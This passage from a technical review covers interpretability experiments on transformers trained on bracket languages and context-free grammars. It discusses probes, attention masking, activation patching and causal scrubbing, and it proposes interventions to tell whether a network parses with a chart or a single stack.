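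They then tested whether a simplified description of the second layer would predict the network's behaviour. When its queries and keys were reduced to as few as four dimensions, the simplified network made nearly the same predictions as the original on familiar bracket structures. It deviated considerably on structures absent from training, which the original handled almost perfectly. Replacing the attention with a strict lookup of the highest-scoring position reproduced the original's behaviour well except on strings nested more deeply than in training, where the simplified network did slightly better. So a description of an attention head can seem correct on familiar data and still fail to predict what the network does on other data.

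In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) analysed whole networks instead of isolated components. They rewrote small trained transformers as programs in a version of RASP, a language whose operations mirror those of a transformer, then deleted every part whose removal left the predictions nearly unchanged. A program passed if it agreed with the network at every position on at least 90% of inputs.

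For brackets of one type with depth at most 4, the recovered algorithm had four lines. Uniform attention averages the symbols so far, and a feed-forward step compares the shares of opening and closing brackets, using the single start marker to set the scale. Another opening bracket is allowed if fewer than four are open, a closing bracket if at least one is open, and the end of the string if none is. The analysis recovers the whole algorithm even though the attention pattern shows no structure.

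At depths 2 and 12, the heads gave opening and closing brackets unequal weights, and the programs were longer versions of the same count. Huang and colleagues connect the unequal weights to the unbalanced attention that Wen and colleagues described. They add that the depth-2 program still made perfect predictions on strings of up to 150 symbols.

These are favourable cases. For each language, the researchers kept the network that generalised best to longer strings, and the method failed on networks that didn't generalise. With only one bracket type, a network also never has to find a particular earlier bracket. Large language models may not have a single clean mechanism even for this task. *Failure by Interference* (2025) traces their errors on balanced parentheses to unreliable components that sometimes outweigh those that reliably promote the right token.

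### An attention edge that a network can't do without

Sharma, Dawes and Raval, in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, asked which pieces of information inside such a network affect its output. They trained two-layer, one-head networks on Dyck(20, 10), using 16, 32 or 64 numbers to represent each position. They measured long-distance accuracy, the share of closing brackets predicted correctly among those whose partner is at least ten positions back. The networks scored 98.2% to 100%.

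The researchers looked for the depth, the distance between two brackets in the parse tree, and the top of the stack. The top of the stack needed no trained probe, because the second layer's head puts about 98% or more of its weight there, compared with 1.3% if it spread its weight evenly. Linear probes on the 64-number network recovered the other two less clearly. Their predictions correlated with the true depth at 0.67 and with the true distance at 0.35, and both correlations fell to 0.18 on strings at least twice as long as any used to fit the probes. Even on ordinary test strings, the distance probe's predictions were worse than always guessing the average, so the paper is generous in calling distance "strongly decodable".

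To test the head, the researchers masked a single connection, from the closing bracket to the true top of the stack, by setting its score to minus infinity before the softmax. They did this in four networks trained on harder languages. Subtracting the reported drops from the original accuracies gives:

| Language | Accuracy before | Accuracy after masking | Guessing among the types |
|---|---|---|---|
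| Dyck(20, 18) | 99.99% | 4.6% | 5.0% |
| Dyck(30, 14) | 99.81% | 3.3% | 3.3% |
| Dyck(40, 10) | 99.93% | 2.2% | 2.5% |
| Dyck(40, 18) | 99.86% | 2.7% | 2.5% |

Without this one connection, the networks predict the bracket type no better than chance, so they have no other route for the information. Masking a randomly chosen connection lowered accuracy by only 1.4 percentage points. That control rules out general fragility to masking but is otherwise weak, because a random connection gets almost no attention weight in a head this focused.

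The researchers then removed the directions that the distance probe had used from the residual stream, and compared the effect with removing the same number of random directions. These are the drops in long-distance accuracy for the network with 64 numbers per position:

| Directions removed | Probe's directions | Random directions |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.0 points | 19.7 points |
| 4 | 0.6 points | 30.1 points |
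| 8 | 1.5 points | 48.5 points |
| 16 | 31.6 points | 62.5 points |
| 32 | 45.8 points | 75.1 points |

Removing up to eight directions of the probe's subspace barely changed the output, while removing random directions did serious harm. The effects of larger removals varied a great deal between runs. Removing the depth direction had no effect in the networks for the harder languages.

The networks may still use the depth and distance they encode. The probes read the output of the last layer, where the head has already found the top of the stack, so removing depth there can't show whether the head needed it beforehand. When the researchers instead removed the probe's directions from the head's queries and keys, attention to the top of the stack fell by 0.78 with 8 directions and by 0.89 with 32. They accept that the head probably uses this information. But they report no control that removes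 random directions in this test, and 32 directions are half of the network's space, so the size of the effect is hard to interpret.

Patching gives firmer evidence of where this step happens. The researchers changed the type of an opening bracket, which made the network predict the wrong closing bracket, and then replaced the vector at the closing position with the one from the unaltered run. Doing this before the second layer's attention did not repair the prediction, so the bracket type hadn't yet reached that position. Doing it after that attention repaired the prediction completely, which was guaranteed because no later step reads other positions.

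### Removing a probe's main direction

Simpler languages, in which a network only has to count, gave the opposite result. In *Emergent Stack Representations in Modeling Counter Languages Using Transformers*, Tiwari, Gupta and Hahn (2025) trained one-layer transformers on single-type brackets and on Shuffle-k languages. A Shuffle-k string interleaves k independent bracket strings, so `([)]` is valid in Shuffle-2, and k counters are enough to check a string. Probes could read each counter from the hidden states far better than they could learn randomly assigned labels. Tiwari and colleagues did not claim that the network uses the counters.

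Singh tried to supply that evidence with a one-layer network with four heads and 64 numbers per position. For each counter, Singh trained a linear probe and used singular value decomposition to extract the single direction w that the probe relies on most. The intervention removes that direction from the hidden state h:

h′ = h − α (w · h) w

Setting α = 1 removes the direction entirely. In Shuffle-6, the share of strings with every prediction correct fell to nearly zero as α rose, while removing random directions had no effect. The share of correct individual predictions fell much less, which is unsurprising because a single error makes the whole string count as wrong. If each prediction is independently right 90% of the time, a 30-symbol string is entirely right only 4% of the time.

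Singh's experiment supports a narrower claim than the paper's conclusion that the stack representation is "causally necessary for model performance". Singh passed the altered states only to the output layer and never re-ran the attention or feed-forward steps. The output layer is linear, and for each type of closing bracket it has to decide whether the depth counter is above zero. Its weights are therefore already a linear test of depth, and a probe trained to read depth from the same vectors will probably find an overlapping direction. The result shows that the output layer reads the counter from roughly where the probe does, but not how the network computes the counter or whether it uses the counter before the last step. Singh leaves interventions in the middle of the network to future work.

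This also explains why removing depth ruins Singh's networks but doesn't harm those of Sharma and colleagues. In a Shuffle language, the correct output depends directly on the depth of each counter. Long-distance accuracy depends only on the type of the bracket at the top of the stack, so a network can lose its record of depth after the lookup and still score perfectly. Whether a network "uses" a variable depends on where the researcher removes it and which predictions they score.

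### Why both results can be true

Wen and colleagues argue that attention needn't reveal the mechanism, while Sharma and colleagues found that a network's accuracy can depend on a single attention edge. The first claim is about the whole set of networks that solve a task, and the second is about particular trained ones. Using an attention head to look up the last open bracket is one of many solutions. Removing that lookup from a network that relies on it ruins its accuracy, but nobody could have predicted from the task alone that training would produce this solution.

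Sharma and colleagues' own runs illustrate this. When they trained a network from one additional random starting point, it reached comparable accuracy, but its first layer did the specialised work. They also ran a small test in which networks had to match verbs to their subjects in made-up English sentences. Masking the link from verb to subject in the second layer cut accuracy to chance in three networks. A fourth sent part of the information through the first layer, and failed completely only when they masked the link in both layers.

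The size of the language may also affect which solution a network learns. In the proof by Wen and colleagues, the network uses a separate direction for each combination of bracket type and depth. Dyck(2, 4) needs 8 directions, which fit easily in their networks' 50 dimensions. Dyck(20, 10) would need 200, but the networks of Friedman and colleagues and of Sharma and colleagues had at most 64 dimensions. Sharp attention avoids the problem by retrieving one bracket at a time. This argument isn't conclusive, because networks can overlap their features. Nobody has tested it by varying the language and the network's width together.

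### From brackets to ambiguous grammars

The balance theorem doesn't transfer directly to cfg3, because its proof inserts matched pairs without limit, while no cfg3 nonterminal can contain itself and no string exceeds 729 symbols. The freedom in attention patterns that the theorem describes does carry over, as Allen-Zhu and Li showed with their uniform-attention model, though that model's predictions were less accurate on the hardest grammar.

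The variation between runs is a more practical warning, since Allen-Zhu and Li trained each model only once. The preference for constituent ends is probably not a fluke, because averages over many heads and strings may well be more stable than a single head's pattern, but the role of any particular head is still an open question.

The probing results apply more directly to some information in cfg3 than to the rest. A network can predict every next symbol in a bracket language without knowing distances in the tree, so those distances are a by-product. In cfg3, accurate prediction depends on the names of finished constituents whose parent is still open. These names are more like the top of the stack in a bracket language, although a model needn't use the directions that a probe picks out. Names that no longer affect prediction are by-products, like tree distance, and the bracket experiments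 give no reason to assume that a model still uses them.

Masking would be harder to interpret in a model like GPT-2 small. The bracket networks had one head per layer and one correct position to read, but GPT-2 small has 144 heads. If a researcher cuts one connection, other heads might deliver the same information, as the first layer partly did in the fourth agreement network. A small effect would therefore not rule out that the model normally uses that connection. A large effect would show that the model reads a certain constituent end, but it would not distinguish a chart parser from a parser that keeps a single stack, because both need to read it.

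Those two parsers differ in how they treat analyses that later symbols rule out, and a Dyck string never has any. So even a complete account of a bracket network, down to its essential edges, would not show whether a model trained on cfg3f keeps an off-tree item until later symbols rule it out.

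## Which interventions would tell the mechanisms apart?

A probe can show that a network's vectors contain an off-tree item. To find out whether the network uses the item, a researcher has to intervene by changing something inside the network while it runs and checking whether its predictions change.

One way to tell the mechanisms apart is edge masking, the method from the bracket experiments, which stops position j from attending to an earlier position i. The other attention weights at j then grow so that they still sum to 1.

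*Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) describes the usual patching procedure. The researcher runs the network on a clean input, such as "The Eiffel Tower is in", and saves its activations. The researcher then runs it on a corrupted input, "The Colosseum is in", once normally and once with one activation replaced by its saved value. If the replacement makes the network answer "Paris", that activation carries information about the landmark.

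A whole vector carries many facts at once, so an interchange intervention on a subspace swaps only part of it:

h′ = h_base + R (Rᵀ h_source − Rᵀ h_base)

Here h_base and h_source are the vectors from the two runs, and the columns of R are perpendicular unit vectors. The formula replaces the base vector's components along those directions with the source vector's and leaves the rest unchanged. As *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) explains, patching a whole layer, a head or a neuron is a special case of this operation.

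Lu, Schmidt and Zhao, in *Do Transformers Learn What Theory Predicts?*, use such swaps to test for a specific algorithm. They trained a small transformer to add 1 to a binary number and wrote down an algorithm with three variables: the bit to copy, the carry and the output bit. For each variable, they used gradient descent to search for directions whose swap would change the network's output as the algorithm predicts. The swaps gave the predicted output 96% to 98% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. When they tested deliberately wrong algorithms the same way, accuracy stayed at chance.

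Causal scrubbing tests a whole explanation at once. The researcher states which facts about the input matter to each part of the network, then replaces that part's activation with one from a random input that shares those facts. If the explanation is right, the network's predictions should stay as good as before. Explanations that are nearly right also tend to score well, because a claimed fact that usually occurs with the true one will preserve most of the performance.

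### Interventions on grammar-trained networks so far

No published study appears to have intervened inside a transformer trained on a locally ambiguous grammar. Parley used such a grammar in November 2026, but the evidence about the network's internals comes from linear probes. *An expressivity analysis of hierarchical modelling in deep transformers via bounded-depth grammars* leaves detailed analysis of trained networks to future work and suggests automated tools such as ACDC, which search for the connections a network needs.

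The closest experiment is in *Mechanistic Evaluation of Transformers and State Space Models* (Arora, Rathi and colleagues, 2025), which sampled strings from a grammar with 20 terminals. Every rule in the grammar ends in a terminal, which counts as the parent of the rule's other symbols. After each string, the network had to complete one parent–child pair. The two symbols can be any distance apart, so a network can't solve the task by looking a fixed number of places back.

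The researchers corrupted the key, the symbol that the question was about, which made the networks less accurate. They then restored the original vector at one position before the second layer. In transformers, restoring it at the position of the key's partner recovered most of the accuracy, so the first layer had already copied the key there, where the second layer could use it. The result was clearer on a simpler task with adjacent pairs. In all but the narrowest transformers, corruption reduced the probability of the right answer to about 5%, and restoring the vector at the partner's position returned it to nearly 100%. Restoring the vector at the key or at the question had no effect.

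Mamba, a network without attention, reached 90% on the simpler task, but the restoration worked at the question. Arora and colleagues initially concluded that Mamba retrieves the answer directly, without first joining the pair. They then patched inside its layers and found that it does join the pair, but usually stores the result at the next key. A coarse patch can therefore miss an intermediate step. The experiment doesn't test for chart parsing, though, because the network retrieves one stored pair and never has to weigh competing parses.

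### What the predictions alone can settle

Some tests need no intervention. In the running example, the prefix ab can continue with c or d, and the string abc has two parses, with probabilities 0.6 and 0.1. An exact parser adds them, giving c a probability of 0.7. A method that needs less computation would score each string by its most probable parse and rescale the scores, giving c a probability of 0.6/0.9 and d a probability of 0.3/0.9. A parser could also keep only one analysis of the prefix.

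| Method | Score of abc | Score of abd | c after ab | d after ab |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum over parses | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| Best parse of each string | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| Commit to X | | | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Commit to Y | | | 0.25 | 0.75 |

A researcher can read a network's probabilities directly, so a gap of 0.03 is easy to detect at a known position. It is much harder to detect in an average, because predicting 0.67 where the true value is 0.70 gives a divergence of only about 0.0025. The relative-attention model's average divergence of 0.00043 on cfg3f could include errors of that size at about one position in six, but serious overcommitment only about once in 750 symbols. The average is therefore much better evidence against a parser that commits early than against one that uses best parses.

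The cfg3 grammars can't separate summing over parses from taking the best parse, because nearly every complete cfg3 string has only one parse. The test needs a grammar with global ambiguity, such as those in the cfg8 and cfg0 families, and prefixes on which the two methods disagree strongly. Suppose three parses with probability 0.2 each lead to c, and one parse with probability 0.4 leads to d. Summing favours c by 0.6 to 0.4, while taking the best parse favours d by 0.4 to 0.2.

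Passing this test rules out best-parse scoring and early commitment, but the network could still be using a table of prefixes, a chart or something else. Failing it wouldn't rule out a chart either. Parley and colleagues explain that different parsing algorithms can fill the same chart with different arithmetic. For example, replacing the sum in the inside recurrence with a maximum gives a chart parser that finds the best parse. When each string fits only one root symbol, the network doesn't need the sum, because a chart of yes-or-no entries is enough to name the root.

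### Masking and averaging attention

In Allen-Zhu and Li's recurrence, the position j where a constituent ends has to attend to the split point i, where its left part ends. Masking attention from j to i in every head should harm the predictions that depend on the whole constituent. An exact parser can identify those predictions in advance, so the researcher can check whether they are the ones that get worse.

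The bracket experiments used a random connection as the control. A better control is a position that ends no constituent but is at the same distance from j, holds the same symbol and gets about the same attention weight as the split point. Such positions can come from other strings. If removing attention to the split point still does more damage than removing attention to the control, the difference can't come from a general preference for nearby positions, a head that avoids the symbol 3, or the removal of more attention.

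A large effect from masking position j's attention to position i is ambiguous, because the mask removes every fact that j reads from i. After ab, for example, position 2 needs two facts from position 1. A small effect is also ambiguous, because a position between i and j may already have read i and can pass the information on to j. The researcher should therefore also hide i from the positions in between.

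Averaging the attention weights tests whether attention has to depend on the string. The researcher replaces each weight with the same head's average at that distance and rescales the weights to sum to 1, first in one layer at a time and then in all layers together. If only distance matters, the predictions will hardly change. If the network finds constituent ends by their content, errors should appear where it needs those ends, most clearly when the averaged layers are the ones that build the larger constituents.

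One control applies the averaging to the position-only model. Attention there already depends only on distance, so any change in the results would indicate a bug in the code. The other control swaps in the attention weights from a different string of the same length, which are as sharp as the originals but point to constituent ends in the wrong places. If averaging does far less damage than this swap, the network can manage with a blurred mixture and mostly needs to avoid wrong information.

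Since fixed attention doesn't rule out a chart, the test shows only whether this particular network depends on selective reading.

### Swapping the name of a finished constituent

The rules that Allen-Zhu and Li print allow a clean small experiment. A level-5 constituent that begins with an 8 followed by a 9 can only continue with another 9. If it begins with a 7 followed by a 9, it can continue with a 9 or a 7. Of the three level-6 nonterminals, only 7 can start with the symbol 2. The following prefixes all come at the start of a string, and each has a single analysis after five symbols:

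| Prefix | Constituents so far | Next constituent | Can 2 come next? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 1 1 1 1 | 8, 9 | 9 | No |
| 2 2 1 1 1 | 7, 9 | 9 or 7 | Yes |
| 3 3 1 1 1 | 8, 9 | 9 | No |

In all three strings, the first constituent ends at position 3, where the symbol is a 1. A researcher can run the network on 3 1 1 1 1, replace the stored nonterminal at position 3 with the one from 2 2 1 1 1, and look at the prediction after position 5. If the network uses the stored nonterminal, 2 should become possible, although the symbols still spell an 8. If it recomputes the nonterminal from the symbols, 2 should stay impossible. As a control, the researcher can swap in the vector from 3 3 1 1 1, which has different symbols but the same nonterminal, so the predictions shouldn't change.

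Three-symbol constituents are easy to recognise without a stored name, so the experiment is more informative for level-4 or level-3 constituents, which can be dozens of symbols long. Swaps at these levels will rarely make an impossible symbol possible, so the researcher needs an exact parser to calculate how the probabilities should change. The calculation alters one chart cell and reruns the steps that depend on it. It requires a prefix parser for a network that predicts the next symbol, and the inside-outside algorithm for one that fills in a blank.

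*Understanding Dynamic Compute Allocation in Recurrent Transformers* (2026) already uses such a reference parser. It ran Nowak and Cotterell's prefix parser on strings that its models had generated from one of Allen-Zhu's grammars, and recorded how the number of possible analyses changed at each symbol and how much arithmetic the parser did. The goal was to learn whether the networks spend more computation on harder symbols, but the same records would also show where a swap should have a large effect.

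The score should compare the size of the change as well as its direction. Zhang and Nanda recommend the logit difference, which here is the log of the ratio of two candidate symbols' probabilities. They found that measuring probability alone can miss parts of a network that work against the right answer. Over thousands of swaps, the observed changes in the logit difference should match the exact parser's changes, and should match those of a parser with scrambled rules, tested the same way, much less well.

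A successful swap would show that the model causally uses the names of finished constituents, but not that it builds a chart, since a stack parser or a network that reads summaries would use those names too.

### Changing an item that later symbols reject

After ab, the X over (0, 2] still affects the prediction, although it turns out to be off-tree in abd. Reducing the weight of this one item gives different results for different methods:

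| Weight of the X | Sum over parses: c, d | Best parse: c, d |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 0.70, 0.30 | 0.67, 0.33 |
| Halved | 0.57, 0.43 | 0.50, 0.50 |
| Removed | 0.25, 0.75 | 0.25, 0.75 |

Halving the X is more informative than removing it, because removal leaves each string with only one parse, and the methods then agree. A parser that had committed to the Y would show no change in either case. However, nobody knows how a network would store the weight. If it stores a logarithm, halving the stored number wouldn't halve the weight, so the researcher first has to calibrate the scale on strings where the right answer is known.

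The printed cfg3 grammar has similar cases. It can produce the opening 1 2 1 1 in two ways. In one, the first two symbols form an 8 and the next two form a 9. Another 9 must follow, so the next symbol is 1 or 3. In the other, the first three symbols form a 9 and the fourth begins an 8, so the next symbol is 2. Each analysis uses three rules with probability 1/3. If strings open with these two kinds of level-5 constituent equally often, the next symbol is 2 with probability one half.

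If the string continues with a 3, the 9 over (0, 3] is not part of the final parse tree. Removing that 9 at position 3 should reduce the probability of a 2 after position 4 to zero, and removing the 8 over (0, 2] should raise it to 1. A parser that had chosen one analysis would respond to only one of these removals, and its probabilities would look wrong even before either removal.

The researcher should find the directions that mark a finished 9 using only strings in which the 9 is on the true tree, then apply them to the off-tree 9. A left-to-right chart parser stores items before it has read enough of the string to determine which are on the true tree, so it has to store both kinds in the same way. Directions that work on both would be better evidence of chart parsing than separate directions for off-tree items, which a flexible search might find by accident.

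Four symbols are few enough for a network to memorise, so the experiment also needs ambiguities that last longer. These may be rare in cfg3f, where one extra symbol usually identifies a constituent. Parley's family of grammars makes them easier to produce, because the researcher can choose the fraction f of symbol combinations that match a rule. With eight symbols per level, the correct tree shape can nearly always be recovered up to about f = 3/8, above the 1/4 used in the training experiments. Raising f further makes whole strings ambiguous, which is useful for comparing summed probabilities with best parses.

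Dead items, which no continuation can use, provide a control. In the prefix 3 1 1, the last two symbols match the rule 9 → 1 1, so CKY enters a 9 over (1, 3]. No constituent can consist of the 3 alone, so this 9 can't affect the next symbol. Removing it should not change the predictions under any mechanism. If they do change, the chosen directions carry something besides that item. Dead items don't affect the output even in a chart parser, so finding out whether the network builds them requires a probe.

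Causal scrubbing can test many off-tree items together. The researcher swaps the vectors at constituent ends between prefixes that agree on the true tree. A stricter version also requires the prefixes to agree on every item that could still matter and on the items' weights. Both swaps should preserve the network's predictions if it follows one tree, but only the stricter swap should preserve them if it also uses the alternatives.

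Off-tree effects would be evidence against a stack that holds a single parse, but sharing results between analyses is more specific to a chart. To test for sharing, a researcher could find a prefix in which one finished constituent belongs to two competing analyses, swap the constituent's label once, and check whether both analyses change. A network that keeps a separate copy for each analysis, like the theoretical construction with one set of heads per tree shape, would need two swaps to change both.

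### Patching the parts before and after the whole forms

The swaps so far don't show whether the network builds large constituents from small ones. To test that, a researcher can take a level-4 constituent with two parts and change the name of the left part at position i, where that part ends. The researcher makes this change after each layer in turn, each time using a previously trained probe to read the name of the whole constituent at position j.

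If the network builds a constituent by combining its parts, changing the representation of the left part in an early layer should change the label of the whole. The same change should no longer affect the label after the layer where the whole forms, and that layer should be later for larger constituents. Changing the representation of the whole after that layer should change the predictions, even though the parts and symbols stay the same. If other heads work out the whole directly from the symbols, changing the left part early should not affect it.

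As a control, the researcher can patch a position at the same distance from j that lies inside a constituent. Once all attention has finished, nothing at i can reach j, so a patch at i loses its effect by then whether or not the model parses. The evidence for combination is an effect on the whole constituent that is present in early layers and disappears well before the last.

Theory doesn't help much in choosing which layer to intervene on beforehand. Doshi, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Platonic Representations in Language Models*, trained next-symbol transformers on grammars with one fixed tree shape and compared their layers with two hand-built algorithms. Both algorithms build the tree upwards in the same way. One then works back down a level at a time, for a total of 2L − 1 steps in a tree with L levels, while the other finishes in a single step, for a total of L + 1.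 Trained networks resembled one or the other, depending on how much data they had seen and how often the data mixed two artificial languages. So a researcher should try every layer on one set of strings and confirm the chosen layer on another.

Doshi and colleagues also found that the trained networks matched the first algorithm better when information the algorithm no longer needs halves in size at each step instead of disappearing at once. A probe could therefore find the name of a part long after the network has stopped using it. Patching before and after the switch distinguishes these leftover names from those the network still uses. Doshi and colleagues' comparison is based on similarities between representations, so it doesn't show which algorithm the networks run.

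Together, the designs distinguish most of the rival mechanisms:

| Account | Mask the split point | Average attention by distance | Swap an on-tree name | Remove a live off-tree item | Change the parts early |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chart parser | More damage than control | Damage, if it reads selectively | Exact change | Exact change | Whole changes |
| Stack with one parse | More damage than control | Damage | Exact change where the prefix is unambiguous | No change after it commits | Whole changes |
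| Layered patterns, best match only | More damage than control | Damage | Exact change where the prefix is unambiguous | No change | Whole changes |
| Table of symbol sequences | Little more than control | Little damage | No change | No change | Whole stays the same |
| Summaries without combination | More damage, including for readers inside a constituent | Damage | Change in the right direction | No definite prediction | Whole stays the same |
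| Fixed wiring | Same as control | None | Depends on what it stores | Depends on what it stores | Depends on what it stores |
| Prediction requirements alone | No definite prediction | No definite prediction | Exact change, if it uses the name | Exact change in total | No definite prediction |
| Measurement artefact | Same as control | Little damage | No prediction | No prediction | No prediction |

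Three results together distinguish the chart parser: exact off-tree changes, constituents that change when their parts change, and one stored item used in several analyses. No single column is enough to identify it.

### How interventions mislead

Removing an important component may have little effect because another part of the network takes over. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) cites work by McGrath and colleagues in which disabling one component activated later ones that normally do little. Patching can also miss components for other reasons. Zhang and Nanda tried to recover the known heads that GPT-2 small uses to complete sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to". Three of these heads copy the right name to the output, but patching heads one at a time detected at most one of the three when they measured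 probability or logit difference. GPT-2 small is also Allen-Zhu and Li's base architecture, so similar misses are likely in a grammar model.

A researcher can find out which heads can replace each other by masking the split point in all 144 heads together, then in smaller sets. Holding later heads at their original outputs during the intervention keeps them from compensating, so the researcher can measure how much each connection contributes in the normal run. If a connection matters only when the later heads are held fixed, the network normally uses it but can do without it.

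Interventions can also create activations unlike any the network met in training, and the resulting errors are weak evidence about how it normally works. Zhang and Nanda compared two ways of corrupting a prompt, adding random noise to a key word's vector and replacing the word with a similar one. In GPT-2 XL, some middle layers looked two to five times as important for recalling facts under noise as under word replacement. In GPT-2 small, one head normally helps by detecting a repeated name, but noise made it appear to hurt performance. The head takes its input almost directly from the word vectors, and the noise largely destroyed its usual attention pattern.

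Researchers can sample as many valid strings as they need from a grammar, so every patch should come from a valid prefix that differs from the base in one constituent, as in the pair 3 1 1 1 1 and 2 2 1 1 1. Setting vectors to zero is riskier because the resulting vectors may be unfamiliar to the network. Averaged attention is also unfamiliar, so a large loss after averaging may come partly from the unusual weights. Researchers can reduce this problem by replacing the weights in one head at a time and comparing the loss with the loss from swapping in weights from another string. Mixing two valid vectors can still produce an unfamiliar one, so researchers should also check that the patched vectors fall within the range that occurs in ordinary runs.

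Subspace patches can fail in a subtler way, which Makelov and colleagues demonstrate with two directions. Suppose a vector has two entries, and the rest of the network reads only the second. The vector is (1, 0) on string A and (−1, 0) on string B, so the first entry distinguishes the strings but doesn't affect the output, and the second could affect the output but is zero on both strings. Patching from A into B along the diagonal direction (1, 1)/√2 gives (0, 1). The network then reads a 1 in the second entry, and its output changes. This makes it look as if the network stores the difference between A and B along the diagonal, but the output changed because the patch activated a pathway that neither string uses.

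They found this in a real language model too. One direction inside a feed-forward layer of GPT-2 small appeared to encode the position of a name, although that layer contributes almost nothing to the task. They argue that such directions probably exist in many feed-forward layers, because the rest of the network ignores many directions in those layers. Searching by gradient descent for a direction that changes the output is likely to find them.

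Patching the residual stream is less prone to the problem, and the researchers found a genuine one-dimensional code for the same information there. For a stored nonterminal, it would also help to split the chosen direction into the part that later layers can read and the part that they can't. In the example, patching only the readable part changes nothing, because the second entry is zero on both strings. With a genuine code, patching that part would still have an effect. A researcher should also patch the whole vector, because if a small subspace has a strong effect and the whole vector has none, the subspace is probably misleading.

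The last problem is that whether a network matches an algorithm can depend on the alignment map. This function translates between the network's vectors and the algorithm's variables, such as the entries of a chart. The matrix R above is a linear alignment map. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove that if the map can be any reversible function, then under fairly weak conditions any network matches any algorithm. One condition is that different inputs lead to different hidden states. The states then contain all the information about the input, so a powerful enough map can carry out the algorithm's computation itself and produce new states that give the desired output.

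Using non-linear maps, Sutter and colleagues matched the algorithm for a name-completion task to language models with random weights, with 100% accuracy. They also matched it to trained models too small to solve the task. A chart parser would be just as easy to "find" this way, even in a network that had never been trained on a grammar.

One safeguard is to allow only linear maps onto a small number of directions, as Lu and colleagues did. But networks don't always store information linearly, so failing to find a chart with linear maps wouldn't prove that there is none. With either linear or nonlinear maps, the search needs controls: it should fail on a network with random weights and on a deliberately wrong grammar. Sutter and colleagues found that the maps needed for a perfect match became simpler as training progressed, so reporting accuracy for maps of increasing complexity is more informative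 than reporting one score.

Even a linear map can match more than one algorithm to the same network. A fair test therefore uses the same search, number of directions and strings for the chart parser, the stack parser and the layered pattern matcher. It then compares the three algorithms on new prefixes where their predictions differ, such as 1 2 1 1, with a network of random weights as the baseline.
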